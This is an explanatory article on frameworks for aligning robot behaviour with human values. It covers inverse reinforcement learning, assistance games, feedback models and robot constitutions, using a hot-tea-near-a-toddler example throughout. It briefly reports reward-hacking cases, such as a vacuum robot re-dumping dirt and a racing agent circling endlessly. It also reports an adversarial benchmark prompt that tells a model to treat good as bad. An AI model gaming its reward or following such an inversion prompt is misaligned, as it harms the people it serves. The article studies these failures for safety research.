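# Frameworks for Aligning Robot Actions with Human Values: What Exists and What Is Missing

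## What it means to align a robot's actions with human values

Value alignment is the problem of getting artificial agents to act according to human values, the standards by which people judge what an agent ought to do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into a technical part, how to build an agent that reliably acts on a given set of values, and a normative part, which values to give it. Both parts arise for robots that run on general-purpose AI models and take open-ended requests in homes, hospitals and workplaces. These robots are a form of embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as an arm, a mobile base or a humanoid.

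Most of the difficulties appear in an ordinary household scene. An adult tells a home robot to quickly bring a grandparent a cup of hot tea while a toddler is playing on the floor.

### From an instruction to a movement

A robot's policy is the rule, usually a learned one, that turns sensor readings and an instruction into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as a conditional probability, which in simplified notation is

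π(A | o), with o = (I, ℓ, q) and A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H).

The inputs are the current camera images I, the instruction ℓ, and the state q of the robot's body, such as its joint positions. The output A is a "chunk" of the next H actions. In the tea scene, I shows the room, ℓ is the adult's sentence, and A is a short sequence of commands to the wheels, arm and gripper.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) computes all of this in one neural network. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text from the internet and fine-tune it on robot data until it outputs actions. The simplest VLAs map an image and a sentence directly to movement, with no intermediate step that a person could read. Others include such a step. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how π0.5 first generates a subtask in words and then conditions its movements on that subtask.

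The other common design separates a planner from a controller. The planner, often a language model that also takes images, breaks the instruction into steps, and a separately trained policy carries each step out:

π(A | o) = π_low(A | I, q, z) · π_high(z | I, ℓ).

The new term z is what the planner passes to the controller, which may be a phrase ("pick up the cup"), a path drawn on the camera image, or a picture of the goal. The instruction ℓ appears only in the planner's factor, so if the planner leaves the toddler out of z, the controller can respond to the toddler only through its own camera input. Real systems often separate the planner and controller less strictly than the formula does. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that the low-level policy can usually also use the planner's internal representations of images and language, and that training then does not force it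 to base its movements on the plan. The planner may therefore send "go around the child" to a controller that never had to rely on such a phrase during training.

In either design, the robot may act on missing or outdated information about the toddler. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLAs take only the current moment as input, because long histories require a lot of computation and can teach a policy to rely on irrelevant cues. A child who crawled behind the sofa three seconds ago is therefore no longer in the input. The models also run only a few times per second, while the robot needs tens of commands per second. Each run therefore produces a chunk of actions, and the robot may still be carrying them out after the scene has changed.

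### What changes when the output is a movement

A reader can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot, but a robot that spills hot tea can burn a child's arm before anyone can intervene, and no later correction undoes the burn. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast for deliberate attacks, which typically produce harmful content from a disembodied model but can cause injury or property damage through a robot. The contrast also applies to robots that nobody has attacked.

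The consequences of a command also depend on the state of the world. Sinha and colleagues give the example of switching off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. "Bring the tea, quickly" is harmless while the toddler is asleep upstairs but dangerous ten minutes later, when the toddler is awake. A filter that examined only the wording would allow the command both times.

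A robot also cannot always fall back on doing nothing. If it freezes while holding a full cup of hot tea above the child, the child is still in danger. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing to stay upright, which is presumably why XPENG (2026), a Chinese manufacturer, lists an independent fail-safe balance controller alongside emergency stops in the press release for its IRON humanoid. The release reports no test of the controller. A robot could hand the decision to a person, but Sinha and colleagues warn that one that defers too readily can overwhelm its human operators and introduce delay. The rule for a robot in doubt therefore has to be something like "get to a state in which stopping is safe, then stop," which in this example means lowering the cup to the counter before waiting.

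Roboticists have long worked on physical safety, which means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of dangerous states such as collisions, falls or excessive force. Formally, if x is the combined physical state of the robot and its surroundings, and F is the set of dangerous states, then x must stay outside F at every moment. Decades of control theory build on this condition and can give strong assurances that a robot meets it.

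Semantic safety is harder to write down. It means respecting common-sense limits that depend on what things are and mean. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Measuring distances or forces would not reveal the problem in either case. They add that the two kinds of safety differ by degree, in how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. Suppose the robot drives slowly, touches nobody and sets the cup down gently on a low table beside the grandparent. Its motion meets the usual physical criteria, but the toddler can reach the table and is scalded two minutes later.

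### Instruction, intent, preference and value

Sinha and colleagues describe alignment as whether a robot *should* do something in the eyes of the people concerned, as opposed to whether it *could*. This leaves open what "should" refers to. Gabriel compares six possible targets: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. A robot can satisfy one of these without satisfying another.

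Alignment could mean, first, that the robot does exactly what the adult said. It would then carry the tea at full speed in a straight line, over the toddler's head, and deliver it hot. Gabriel illustrates this problem with an agent that was trained to maximise its score in a racing game and circled endlessly without finishing the race.

The adult wanted tea for the grandparent and an unharmed child, but nobody spells out the second part. The intent behind an instruction is what the person wants to bring about, which the words may state incompletely. Gabriel thinks that working out intent from words may require a full model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Even with such a model, a difficulty would remain because intentions can be harmful or misinformed. For example, the adult may not know that the toddler has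 just come into the room.

A preference is a particular person's ranking of one outcome or behaviour over another. The adult intends the tea to arrive piping hot, but the grandparent may prefer it lukewarm, so the robot can fulfil the adult's intent while frustrating the grandparent's preference. Preferences are also hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose the robot's cameras have recorded the adult carrying tea past the toddler every morning for a month. The adult might value speed over a detour, or might trust a practised human hand and be appalled to see a machine do the same. The recordings fit both explanations equally well. Gabriel describes this problem, known as degeneracy, in which many different ways of scoring what matters would make the same observed behaviour optimal. The recordings also contain no spill, and Gabriel notes that behaviour provides little evidence about preferences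 in rare situations such as emergencies, where they may matter most.

A robot could instead act on what the adult would prefer if rational and fully informed. This solves the case where the adult has not noticed the toddler, but not the case where a person knows the risk to someone else and does not care, since on Hume's view a fully informed and instrumentally rational person can have any goal. A robot could also act on people's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them. Withholding the tea because caffeine disturbs the grandparent's sleep might serve the grandparent's health, but it would override their autonomy, which Gabriel counts among the ordinary parts of well-being. The robot would also still need to weigh the interests of the three people in the room against each other.

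Gabriel favours values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society". His main reason is that principles can combine the other targets. A principle like the one John Stuart Mill defended, that people may act as they wish unless they harm others, would let the adult decide what to serve and how fast, unless the speed endangered the child. This is attractive, but Gabriel accepts that it leaves the difficulty of choosing the principles and deciding who chooses them. He holds that the central task is to find principles fair enough that people who disagree about morality can endorse them, without first settling which moral theory is true.

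His comparison of the six targets deals mainly with one person and one agent, but the tea scene has three people. The adult who gives the instruction is the user, and anyone else the robot affects is a bystander. The toddler and the grandparent are therefore both bystanders, even though the tea is for the grandparent, who is also better able to complain than the toddler.

A person's trust in a robot, meaning their willingness to rely on it, can differ from the robot's trustworthiness, meaning how far it merits that reliance in a given setting. For example, the adult may stop watching after twenty uneventful deliveries. If the toddler was at nursery for all twenty, those deliveries are little evidence of how the robot will behave when the toddler is home. People can also trust a robot less than it merits. Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot that never causes a hazard can still feel unsafe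 to the people around it.

### Alignment as a continuing process

Researchers do not agree on what value alignment means. For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus for work published up to November 2023. After screening the 734 results and following up bibliographies, they analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers and the full text of 85. They found that definitions varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing, and that some researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. McKinlay and colleagues treat values as the most general level, goals as what values amount to in a particular context, and preferences as priorities among options. In the tea scene, the child's safety is a value, delivering the tea without burning anyone is a goal, and choosing the longer route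 over the shorter one is a preference.

Their own definition of alignment is an "ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that aims to express abstract values and implement them in diverse contexts. The process has to respect the cognitive limits of both people and machines and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. In the first of its two stages, identification and operationalisation, people express their values, reconcile them where they conflict, and turn them into something an agent can use in a given situation. In the second, calibration, people and agents detect and correct misalignment, which may require returning to the first stage.

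Alignment is defined as a process because what a robot must align with changes. McKinlay and colleagues imagine a social care robot that may need to behave quite differently towards a patient, a nurse and a relative, and to switch in the time it takes to travel between their rooms. In the tea household, a table that was out of reach in March may be within reach in May. The robot can also influence people, who may drift from their own ideals through dealing with it. Some misalignment is tolerable. Inoffensive computer-generated art that is not to a viewer's taste does little harm, whereas a sentencing system biased against one group does serious harm. Deciding how much misalignment to tolerate is itself a value judgement.

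The review is better evidence about the literature than about robots. One person coded all the papers, which were in English, and the review describes the resulting perspective as predominantly Western. The search covered only papers tagged as computer science, partly to remove irrelevant engineering papers, which may have also excluded some robotics research. Within those limits, two findings bear directly on the tea scene. Most papers considered alignment between only two agents, and the research had neglected calibration.

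### What a unified framework would have to supply

A framework that covered every step from human values to a robot's movements would need at least the five parts below. This list is a provisional way to judge frameworks, not an established standard.

| Part | What it has to settle | In the tea scene |
|---|---|---|
| A source of values | Whose judgements count, and how anyone finds them out | The adult's request, the grandparent's wishes, the safety of a toddler who can state neither |
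| A representation | The form in which the values enter the system: a score, a rule, a limit, examples | "Keep hot liquids away from small children", or a numerical penalty for coming near |
| A route to movement | How the representation changes what the motors do | A wider path, a lower speed, a different place to set down the cup |
| A rule for uncertainty and disagreement | What happens when the robot's model is unsure or people want incompatible things | Ask, wait with the cup on the counter, or give the child's safety priority |
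| A way to check the result | Evidence that the behaviour is acceptable, before and during use | Trials with a moving child-sized dummy, then monitoring in the home |

The choice of values and the technical method constrain each other. Gabriel argues against the "simple thesis" that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then add whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, fits most easily with moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. Rights are harder to guarantee in such a system, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would raise the total. How engineers represent values can therefore unintentionally narrow the range of values a robot can act on.

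Five research traditions offer material for such a framework. In the first, researchers use people's demonstrations, corrections and choices to infer what they want, and express it as a reward function, a numerical score of behaviour that the robot then maximises. In the second, developers write values down, for instance in a robot constitution, a list of rules or principles for the robot's model to follow. In the third, they train the robot under safety constraints, limits on behaviour that it must not break even to succeed at the task. In the fourth, mutual adaptation, the person and the robot learn about each other during use, so the person's expectations change along with the robot's behaviour. In the fifth, safety engineers assume that some failures will not be prevented and try to limit the residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after all safety measures are in place.

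## The first approach: infer what people want from what they do

The first approach starts from the fact that people are bad at writing down their objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. Rewarding a tea robot for speed and penalising spills would leave similar gaps, because nobody thinks to list everything that a hot cup should not pass over.

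People's actions still carry information about what they want. An adult carrying a full cup who walks around the toddler has shown that the detour is worth a few seconds. Researchers in this tradition therefore have the robot start uncertain about the objective and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would rather not put a specific purpose into a machine, and hope for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

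### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and the agent searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined in 2000, starts from measurements of someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that this behaviour maximises.

To keep the search manageable, many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

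r_θ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₙφₙ(s).

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The features φ are quantities that a designer chose in advance, such as the tilt of the cup, the robot's speed and its distance from the table. The algorithm has to find the weights θ, which express how much each feature matters to the person. If the adult carries ten cups slowly and perfectly level, the algorithm will find weights that penalise tilt and speed.

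Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using IRL by itself for value alignment. The first is easy to fix. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but it should not adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Its objective has to be to maximize the person's reward, which it can do better as it learns more about what that reward is. The second flaw is that IRL assumes the person is doing the task well, as if no robot were there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A good teacher explains the steps, points out where the spare beans are and shows what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long, and a good pupil asks questions, but the standard IRL model includes none of this.

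### A game with one shared reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) includes the human's teaching in the model. It is a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, called its belief, and updates it as the human acts. In later work, researchers usually call such games assistance games.

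Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone programming either behaviour as a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make only two items. The robot can then make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would do best to make two staples, but the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 of immediate reward and gains about 4 from the robot's output.

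The idea was tested on a simulated robot in a grid world with several areas of high reward, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An "expert" demonstration went directly to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. An "instructive" demonstration visited more of the valuable areas, and the robot then performed better on all three measures. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the results are evidence of what good teaching would achieve, not of how people teach. They do suggest a practical problem that the paper also raises, which is that experienced users are likely to exaggerate their behaviour to help the robot learn, and a robot that assumes they are just working efficiently will misread it.

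Uncertainty about θ also gives the robot a reason to defer. Suppose that slowing down beside the sofa is worth 2 to an adult who wants care and −1 to an adult who wants speed, while carrying on as before is worth 0 to both. A robot that considers the two equally likely expects 0.5 from slowing down and 0 from carrying on. If it lets the adult choose, an adult who wants care will slow it down (2) and an adult who wants speed will leave it alone (0), so the expected value is 1. In general, if U is the unknown value of an action and doing nothing is worth 0, then

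E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of letting an informed person decide, and the right side is the value of acting on the robot's own best guess. The two sides are equal once the robot is sure whether U is positive or negative, so the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. The inequality also assumes that the person is paying attention and judges correctly.

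CIRL defines the problem more than it explains how to build a robot that solves it. To play the best pair of strategies, the human and the robot would have to coordinate before the game starts, as if someone could program them both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is infeasible with a real person, and leave open how the two would arrive at compatible strategies on their own.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

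People give robots information in many forms, and for years researchers wrote a separate algorithm for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single formula. Whatever a person does, they treat it as a choice c from a set of options C, with probability

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β · r_θ(c′)), summing over all options c′ in C.

The term r_θ(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option stands for. The number β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best. Economists and psychologists have long used this model, known as Boltzmann or noisy rationality. To apply it, a designer has to specify the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for.

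| Feedback | The person's options | In the tea scene |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The adult guides the arm around the play mat |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given, each of which bends the rest of the path smoothly | The adult holds the arm back near the sofa |
| Comparison | The paths that the robot has presented | The adult prefers the detour to the direct path |
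| Stop command | Switching the robot off, or letting it continue | The adult hits the button as the cup swings towards the child |

Jeon and colleagues adapt an earlier model, the off-switch game, to infer a person's preferences from a stop command. Switching the robot off corresponds to it staying where it is for the rest of the task, and leaving it on corresponds to the path it was about to follow. A person who presses the button has therefore ranked staying still above that path, and the robot can use that ranking next time. This reading can go wrong in the tea scene, where an adult who sees that a frozen robot would hold hot tea above the child may leave the button alone. The formula would then count the adult's restraint as approval of the path.

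The formula also covers less obvious evidence. A robot could obey the instruction "do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The arrangement of a room is evidence too, since someone must have lined up the shoes by the door. By the same reasoning, a robot should be able to infer something about a household from a stair gate and a row of mugs on a high shelf before anyone gives it an instruction.

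Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to several pieces of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of the pieces, provided that they are independent given θ. In their experiments on which type of feedback a robot should request, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

This is the most literal unification any of the five traditions offers, but it covers only how to interpret evidence, not whose choices count or what the robot should do when people disagree. According to the meta-review of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reviewers at first wondered whether the framework was more than a literature review. They accepted it because it helps researchers compare existing methods and because it adds one new idea, "meta-choice", which means that a person's decision to hit the off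 button when they could have nudged the arm is itself informative.

### The tea example in numbers

Take the payoffs from the sofa again. The robot has two hypotheses about the adult, "careful" and "fast", each with probability 0.5, and β is 1. The adult pulls back on the arm to slow it down. The probability of this correction under each hypothesis is

P(slow | careful) = e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.881

P(slow | fast) = e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.269.

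By Bayes' rule, the new probability of "careful" is

(0.5 × 0.881) / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.269) ≈ 0.77.

A second identical correction raises that probability to about 0.91, and the robot now slows down without help. It also has less reason to ask, since letting the adult decide is now worth only 0.09 more than slowing down unprompted, compared with 0.5 at the start. If an interruption makes the adult worse off by 0.1, the robot will stop asking.

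Now suppose the adult slowed the arm because of the toddler, and wants the tea quickly when the room is empty. Neither of the robot's hypotheses includes the toddler, so the robot has become confident in a wrong explanation. The error does no harm at first, because a robot that is always slow is also slow near the toddler.

On the next three mornings the toddler is at nursery, and the adult, who is in a hurry, gets the robot to speed up each time, either by pushing it or by answering its question. The probability of choosing speed is 0.119 under "careful" and 0.731 under "fast", so these three choices lower the probability of "careful" from 0.91 to about 0.04. Asking is now worth only 0.09 more than carrying on, which is again too little to justify the interruption. On Saturday the toddler is back on the floor, and although the robot has followed the formula correctly in every update, it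 carries the tea past at full speed without asking.

Adding a third hypothesis, "careful when the toddler is near", would fix this case but would not help with a sleeping dog or a visitor on crutches. More generally, Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, it may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

Mehta and Losey (2022) produced this kind of failure in an experiment described in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They paired a real robot arm with 500 simulated people, each of whom cared to a different degree about three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above a table. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and then chose between pairs of paths ten times. DemPref, an existing Bayesian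 method, did well when it had all three features, and better than Mehta and Losey's own algorithm. When it had only two, it got worse as the simulated people answered more questions, because it attributed every answer to those two features.

### Learning the reward without a list of features

Mehta and Losey's remedy is to do without the list. They train a neural network to map states directly to rewards, using the rule that whatever the person did should score higher than nearby alternatives. When a person guides the arm along a path ξ, the software generates slightly distorted copies ξ̂ and trains the network to increase

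P(ξ preferred to ξ̂) = exp R(ξ) / (exp R(ξ) + exp R(ξ̂)),

where R is the total reward along a path. Corrections work the same way, with the robot's original movement as one of the inferior alternatives. If the person ranks several paths, the network learns the ranking. An optimiser then searches for the path with the highest learned reward, which avoids the trial and error that would be slow or unsafe with a person standing next to the arm. The software trains three such networks at once, and it can choose questions on which they disagree.

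In the user study, 15 people from the campus community taught a robot arm with seven joints. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from the person, and five to scoop and pour. Each participant used four learning algorithms, with six interactions for each. For the unified method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. Its average regret, the gap in reward between the ideal path and the learned one, was the lowest in all three tasks. The difference from all three other methods was significant in the distance task, which is the closest to the tea scene. In the other two tasks, it was significant for two of the methods but not for behaviour cloning, which copies the person's movements directly. Participants rated the unified method the best learner. They also preferred it to the two slower methods, though Mehta and Losey note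 that this may partly reflect waiting time, which was about 10 minutes for the unified method and more than 15 for the slower ones.

With five people per task, the study is good evidence that the method can learn a simple path from a handful of interactions, but weak evidence about anything broader. The feature-free network is flexible, but methods that used features directly often did better in simulations where the robot knew every relevant feature. The network can only learn from what is in its input, so the toddler's position has to be part of that input, and at least one of the six interactions has to take place with the toddler there. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the robot will learn behaviour that is safe around people unless designers add explicit limits on speed or workspace.

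### Using language to say what matters

An adult could avoid the problem by saying, "Slow down because of the baby." Recent work uses language like this to tell the robot which features exist, then uses demonstrations to work out how much each one matters. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps the weighted sum of features from classical IRL but lets people add features over time through spoken or written corrections. In the tea scene, the sentence about the baby would add distance from the toddler as a feature, and the adult's next few demonstrations would show how far away the robot should stay. Designers then don't have to foresee everything before deployment, but someone still has to notice the danger and mention it.

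Even with a complete list of features, many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, which is the degeneracy that Gabriel describes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that early IRL methods used a rule of thumb to choose one candidate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how bad the candidates can be. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a sensible explanation is that they like apples more, but an equally accurate one is that they value exactly this sequence of purchases and nothing else. The paper also cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, because it cannot rule out that people act to satisfy their preferences as *little* as possible.

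Researchers reply that a robot can use instructions as well as observation. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses the instruction to mark which parts of the state are relevant, and training penalises any reward function whose output changes when only irrelevant parts change. If every demonstration used a blue mug, for example, the robot should not learn to prefer blue mugs. When the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstrations to clarify it. The technique reduces the number of competing explanations, but the result depends heavily on what the language model marks as relevant. "Bring the tea quickly" does not mention a toddler, and if the model marked the toddler as irrelevant, training would teach the robot to ignore the child.

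In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for gaps in what people have shown it. If the cup is level in every demonstration, the person probably cares about tilt. If its distance from the table varies widely, either the person does not care about distance or the demonstrations did not cover it adequately. The robot explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. With these targeted requests, it recovered the true reward significantly better than with random questions or passive data collection. The robot can only ask about features it already represents, so the method complements the work on adding new ones.

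### People are not noisily rational

Inferring what people want from what they do requires a model of how they choose. The Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes but treats them as random, so they average out over many choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are systematic. People settle for options that are good enough, weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge small probabilities, and are influenced by how a question is framed. An adult who has never seen a scald may underestimate the risk every morning for a year. A robot that assumes random error would treat that year of choices as strong evidence that the adult accepts the risk.

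A teacher's physical limits can bias demonstrations. Mehta and Losey imagine a teacher who cannot reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short of the intended goal. They suggest combining types of feedback, since the same person could still recognise the right path when comparing two, but they have not tested this.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a more general fix. They model people as "resource-rational", making sensible use of limited time and attention. A designer could instead build in a list of known biases, but the list would miss any that psychologists have not yet discovered. If people are resource-rational, a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what they want than a hurried one, and a failed plan can still show what someone was trying to do. The tea robot would then give less weight to a push from an adult who is on the phone than to a considered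 answer after breakfast. That seems right for questions of taste, but a designer would have to make sure that the robot never discounted a panicked grab at the arm.

### Assistance games at a larger scale

For most of their history, assistance games remained toy problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, but the number of possible goals stayed small. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled assistance games to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. In its version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house and an assistant helps without knowing what the house should look like. Each correct block earns one point and each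 wrong block loses one.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues separated prediction from planning. Their network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated human, their assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3 per cent.

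Real people then built the same house alone and with three helpers. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human, and they needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. The assistant also generalised from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

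Laidlaw and colleagues also recorded five people building houses and tested how well eight models of human choice predicted their actions. They measured this with cross-entropy, where lower is better. Two models that assumed people approximately maximise their reward scored about 12.2 and 6.9. The best model that only imitated the recorded people scored 1.9, but it built more slowly than they did. A hybrid that combined imitation with planning scored 2.0, worked at roughly human speed and produced the best assistants. These results support Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism of noisy rationality, at least in this game, and show that an assistance game can work without assuming it.

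It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a home. A player loses a point for a misplaced block but can remove it, while a scald is permanent. The participants also saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted. The original argument for this approach was that people cannot specify their objectives, but this experiment does not test that claim because it gave every participant a complete specification. Research on two-way value learning drops the assumption that the person knows the goal from the start.

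### Preferences are not values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if the robot overcame these difficulties and learned the adult's preferences perfectly, it would still not have learned the adult's values. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason for the ranking, which people rely on when they meet something new. An adult who prefers the detour may be thinking of the child's safety, the clean carpet or the grandparent's nerves. These reasons lead to the same path today, but would lead to different ones when the child is upstairs and the carpet is at the cleaner's.

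Philosophers call concepts such as safety, health and helpfulness "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people evaluate their options under several of these concepts, weigh the results against each other where they can, and only then decide. Preferences result from this process. Sometimes the weighing fails. In their example, a person choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two or to call them equal. A single numerical reward cannot represent that, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

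Reward learning could represent each value as a feature and use weights to set how much each one counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this but consider it insufficient. It assumes that people can always trade one value for another at some rate. It also treats a concept like helpfulness as a measurement, although judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do. They suggest that language models, which have learned a good deal about how people use such words, might supply part of what is missing if developers embed them in a more structured model of human reasoning. Developers can also keep several rewards separate, or treat some values as limits and maximise the rest.

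CIRL is also hard to apply to the tea scene because it has only one human player, so the toddler and the grandparent matter only as far as the adult cares about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version with several people as an interesting extension, and Jeon and colleagues describe how to combine different people's preferences ethically as an open problem. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that adapting to the user may be desirable for home robots, whereas designers of safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars might need to impose fixed constraints. A home robot handling hot tea near a toddler belongs in both categories.

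Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. For example, a robot can reasonably learn how hot the grandparent likes the tea by watching which cups come back full. For a general-purpose assistant, they argue that the target should be standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. A robot could not learn those standards by watching one adult for a month.

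## The second approach: write the values down, and decide whose they are

A household could also tell the robot its standards directly. A parent can write "never set a hot drink down where a small child can reach it" in ten seconds, and the rule applies the first time a cousin's toddler visits, even though nobody has shown the robot what to do around that child. The grandparent can read the rule and object to it, which nobody in the house could do with a list of learned reward weights. If the rule is wrong, someone can change one line without giving new demonstrations.

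Until recently, engineers had no way to make a robot use rules written in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recounts that roboticists said in 2009 they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into a robot because the laws were in English. Language models removed that obstacle. A developer puts the text of a robot constitution at the start of the model's prompt, so the model reads the rules along with each request. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a chatbot's model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

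Sermanet and colleagues argue that models need written rules even if some know enough to write sensible ones themselves. Models differ in what they have learned, and the small, fast models suited to robots may lack safety knowledge that larger ones have. A shared text gives all of them the same standard. It also lets people take control by editing it, and lets a model cite the line on which it based a refusal.

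### From photographs and injury reports to rules

Earlier robot constitutions were short lists that developers wrote by hand, and developers will not think of everything that can go wrong in a kitchen. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead had models generate the rules from pictures of real places.

They start with a frame from videos recorded in homes and offices by mobile robots and by people wearing head cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that takes both images and text, suggests an edit that would make the scene hazardous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the edit. Gemini then invents several contexts for the edited image. For each context, it writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. In one tabletop scene, the edit added a chainsaw, and Gemini wrote the rule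 "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts are needed because picking up the chainsaw is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

The other source is a US surveillance system that collects injury reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. Gemini turned the system's 338,265 cases from 2023 into first-person scenarios, each with actions that would raise or lower the risk of injury. In the published experiments, these scenarios served as test questions, while the rules in the generated constitutions came only from the images.

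This process yields thousands of overlapping rules. The most successful way to combine them was to go through them one at a time, adding a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and it created no ethical conflict with the rest.

A language model then invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more counterexamples. For instance, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so the robot might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The model therefore amends the law to require the robot to minimise harm instead. In the tea scene, the rule "never move a hot drink near a child" would fail if the toddler was already reaching for a cup that only the robot could take away. An amendment could let the robot approach to remove the danger. After about ten rounds, the rules tended to become general,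 wordy and similar to one another.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measured

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark. Almost all of its nearly three million instructions are for training. The evaluation set has 2,273, of which 1,140 have human labels. For each question, the model receives a context, an instruction and sometimes a picture, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. The answer is correct if it matches people's judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable.

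Gemini answered the questions twice with each constitution. The second time, to imitate a compromised model, the prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to strictly follow its constitution if it had one.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
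| Generated, 32 rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Generated, 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Generated, 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

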